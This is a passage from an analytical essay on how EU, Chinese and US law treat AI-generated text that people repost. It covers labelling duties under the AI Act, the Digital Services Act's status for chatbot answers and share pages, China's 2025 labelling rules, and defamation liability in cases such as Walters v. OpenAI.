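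The exemption does not cover people who regularly earn money from the activity or do it as part of a job, business or freelance work. A blogger with 50 readers and a small but steady advertising income therefore has a duty that the vaccine poster does not. The sales manager who posts about a conference on LinkedIn is also acting professionally, and either the manager or the employer is the deployer. Whether the post needs a label depends on its subject. The Commission excludes ordinary advertising from the labelling rule but includes economic developments that people might debate, so praise for the company's conference stand probably needs no label, while a post about interest rates might.

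A newspaper is clearly a deployer when its editors use AI. If it publishes an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision, it must either label the summary or have someone review it. The Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the grammar or approving the text at a glance does not count, and if an AI system substantially rewrites the text after the editor has approved it, the review no longer exempts it from labelling. Such a review is much more demanding than the light editing that researchers have observed among chatbot users.

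The rule is harder to apply when a newspaper buys its text from someone else. If the Chicago Sun-Times reading list had appeared in Europe, the review exception could not have applied, because nobody checked the books. But the newspaper may not have been the deployer. The Commission does not count a company as a deployer if it commissions an advertisement but has no say in whether the agency uses AI. By that reasoning, the duty might have fallen on Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who used ChatGPT, and not on the newspaper or on King Features, which had banned AI. The duty may not have applied at all, because a list of summer novels may not be a matter of public interest.

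The owner of a content farm earns money from it and is therefore a deployer, even if they are outside the EU, as long as they expect people in the EU to read the articles. Claiming to review the articles does not exempt the owner. The Commission does not accept automated review or the mere existence of an editorial policy as sufficient, and it expects the site to name whoever is legally responsible. An invented author cannot be legally responsible, but the owner could name a company and say that an employee read everything. An authority would then have to ask for evidence, such as who reviewed each article and whether they had time to do it.

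The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized businesses. A content farm that publishes 5,000 articles a month, with 200 page views each at half a cent per view, earns $60,000 a year. A single fine could therefore not exceed $1,800, while reviewing the articles would cost $25,000 a month.

The owner can instead skip the review and satisfy the disclosure rule at almost no cost by putting a clear notice on each article that AI wrote it. Article 50 can therefore make readers more cautious, but it doesn't limit how many unreviewed articles a farm publishes. It also leaves out much of what farms write about. For example, a personal essay by an invented retired teacher may deceive readers without informing them on any matter of public interest.

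Platforms that only carry other people's posts are not deployers either. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels but cannot require it under this law. A chatbot must tell users that they are talking to a machine, but only in direct interaction. When a user passes on an answer, the new readers get no notice unless the user adds one.

### Private messages and public pages in the Digital Services Act

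The EU's *Digital Services Act* governs platforms, search engines and other services that carry or store information. It protects a company that hosts other people's content from liability for illegal material until the company learns of it, after which the company must act quickly. The act's recitals, or explanatory notes, state that users should be liable for illegal content they post where national or EU law provides for it. They also rule out any general duty to monitor content. Many false chatbot answers are legal to post, so often neither the user nor the platform has to remove them.

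The law treats a service as an online platform only if it stores users' information and disseminates it to the public. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines dissemination to the public as making information available, at the request of the user who provided it, "to a potentially unlimited number of third parties". The number of people who actually read the information makes no difference. An email is private because the sender chooses a finite number of recipients. A group chat is public if it admits everyone automatically, without somebody deciding who may join, and otherwise private.

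A chatbot's reply is on the private side of this line because only the person who asked receives it. It also fails the definition because the model, not the user, produced the text. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) accepts that model outputs are therefore not hosted content, but argues that users' stored prompts are. The Act does not protect a service for information it provides itself, so a developer would probably struggle to claim that protection for its chatbot's answers. Even without the protection, the developer would be liable only if another law made it so.

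A public share page comes much closer to dissemination, because anyone with the link can open it without the user's approval. But Lorente and Gardhouse think ChatGPT's shared conversations fall short, because ChatGPT has no public gallery or feed where people can find them. They think the test is met by custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users can adapt and list publicly.

That argument is convincing for a link sent to one colleague, but less so once the page appears in Google. The hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations in search results were about as easy to reach as any web page. But the Act also requires the user to have directly requested the dissemination, and many Grok users did not know that pressing the share button would make their conversations searchable. Oddly, a developer that failed to warn its users could then argue that their conversations were never legally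 disseminated to the public. It could also argue that sharing is only a minor feature of the chatbot, since the Act exempts some minor features.

The status of ChatGPT's search function is clearer, because on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its search users there at 159.1 million. The additional duties do not apply until January 2027. They include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. OpenAI could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

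How far these duties apply to ordinary conversation is unsettled. Citing Politico, Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that a request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

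How broad a view the Commission takes matters a great deal for relays, because a risk assessment can consider all of a service's answers together, while most of the other rules apply to one text, post or publisher at a time. Outside researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. If the Commission takes a broad view, researchers might ask how many people received the same false answer, which no single user can know.

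### China's rule for everyone who posts

China's labelling rules cover private users. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the rules in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September that year. Anyone who publishes AI-generated content through an online platform must declare that it is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling tool. The rules also forbid maliciously removing, altering or hiding labels.

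Platforms also have to check the file's metadata, which is information stored with a file but not normally visible to readers, for a mark showing that the content is AI-generated. If they find one, they label the post as generated. If there is no mark but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, they label it as possibly generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected of being generated.

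| Who posts generated text about public health | European Union | China, when posting on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Private user with no income from posting | No duty to label | Must declare it |
| Newspaper whose editor checked it and whose publisher takes responsibility | No duty to label | Must declare it |
| Content farm that checked nothing | Must label it | Must declare it |

The Chinese rule is simpler because nobody has to decide whether a user was acting professionally or whether an editor checked the text carefully enough. But it gives users no reason to review the text, since they must declare it either way. The European exception does give a reason to review, at least to publishers who would prefer not to label their articles.

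The Chinese checks are also weaker for text than for pictures. An image file can carry its metadata to the platform, but copying a paragraph from a chatbot leaves the metadata behind. The platform then depends on the user's honesty or its own detection software. A chatbot's developer may supply text without a visible label if the user asks, as long as the developer explains the user's duty and keeps a record for at least six months. That record could help investigators after a serious case, but it doesn't help the platform identify which posts to label.

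Counts of punished accounts or deleted posts, like other removal figures, are poor evidence of how well users comply. A better test would be to post a sample of chatbot-written paragraphs without declaring them and count how many the platforms label.

### One reader is enough for defamation

In American defamation law, a statement is "published" once one person other than its subject receives it. A private chatbot answer can therefore count as a publication, even though it is not dissemination to the public under the European rules. The person suing must usually also show that the statement was false, that a reader would take it as fact, that the defendant was at fault and, in many cases, that the statement caused harm.

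A defamation claim over chatbot text is hard to win when the only reader didn't believe it, as *Walters v. OpenAI* shows. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl soon established that this was wrong and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI, but in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him. It found that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he already knew, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he could recover damages.

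Riehl acted as a safeguard in that case by checking the answer and keeping it private. The ruling offers much less protection once a user posts such an answer, because readers may never see ChatGPT's warnings and may trust the person who posted it. The ruling also does not bind other courts, because it came from a trial court. Another prominent case, the activist Robby Starbuck's 2025 suit against Meta over false statements by its AI, was settled that August without a ruling.

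A person who repeats a defamatory statement is traditionally as liable as the person who first made it, even if they name their source. Writing "ChatGPT says" before an accusation is therefore no defence in itself. If the accusation concerns a private individual, failing to check it may be negligent. If it concerns a politician or another public figure, the poster is liable only if they knew it was false or had serious doubts about it. Failing to check is not normally enough, although deliberately avoiding the truth can be. A user who posts a false claim about a senator without checking it may face less legal risk than one who checks, begins to doubt it and posts it anyway.

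Users may have a further defence under Section 230, the 1996 law that protects American platforms from liability for what others post. The law also covers any "user" who passes on information from "another information content provider". In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's highest court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. A person who copies a chatbot's answer could argue that the developer provided it. A plaintiff could respond that the user helped create the answer by asking for it. That argument is stronger if the user requested an attack on a named person than if they asked a neutral question.

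If that defence succeeds, the victim cannot win damages from the user or the platform and must seek them from the developer. The developer can reply that it gave the answer to only one person, with a warning. Under a common rule, it may still be liable for repetition it could reasonably have expected, although the victim would have to prove fault. A developer whose chatbot has a copy button would struggle to argue that copying was unforeseeable.

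If the defence fails, the victim may have too many people to sue. Suppose 10,000 users each post the same false accusation and 50 people see each post. The accusation gets 500,000 views in total, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over a post that 50 people saw, and 10,000 separate lawsuits would be impractical.

### Whether private users should stay exempt

Europe has good reasons for not requiring private users to disclose that they used a chatbot. People use chatbots to correct their grammar, write in a second language or find words for something difficult, and a legal duty to disclose this would burden ordinary speech. Some would post less, including people with something valuable to say. In the United States, such a duty would also raise constitutional objections, because it would force people to make a statement about their own writing.

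Such a law would also be very hard to enforce. In the illustrative week described earlier, users posted 10 million chatbot outputs. Spending one minute on each would require more than 4,000 full-time staff, and officials would still have to prove that a machine wrote the text. AI-text detectors would help them find suspicious posts but would also flag some that people wrote themselves. Because almost everyone could break the law without consequence, the authorities might use it mainly against people they already dislike.

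The exemption depends on why someone posts, even when many people see the post. The vaccine poster's 100,000 followers get no label and no promise of review, although a professional who published the same text would have to provide one or the other.

Lawmakers could instead apply the duty only to widely viewed posts. In the uneven version of the illustrative week, 1,000 of the 10 million posts got 400,000 views each, together making up 80% of all views. A rule that applied only after a post reached 100,000 views would not affect 9,999 of every 10,000 posters. A label added at that point would still cover the remaining 300,000 views of each popular post, or 60% of all views. The platform already counts views, so it could ask the user then whether a chatbot had written the text.

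Some users would lie, and a label would not correct a false claim. The rule would also miss an error that spread through thousands of small posts, all well below the threshold. Still, it would apply only to the few private users whose posts resemble publishing, and it seems easier to justify than exempting all private users or requiring all of them to declare a chatbot's help.
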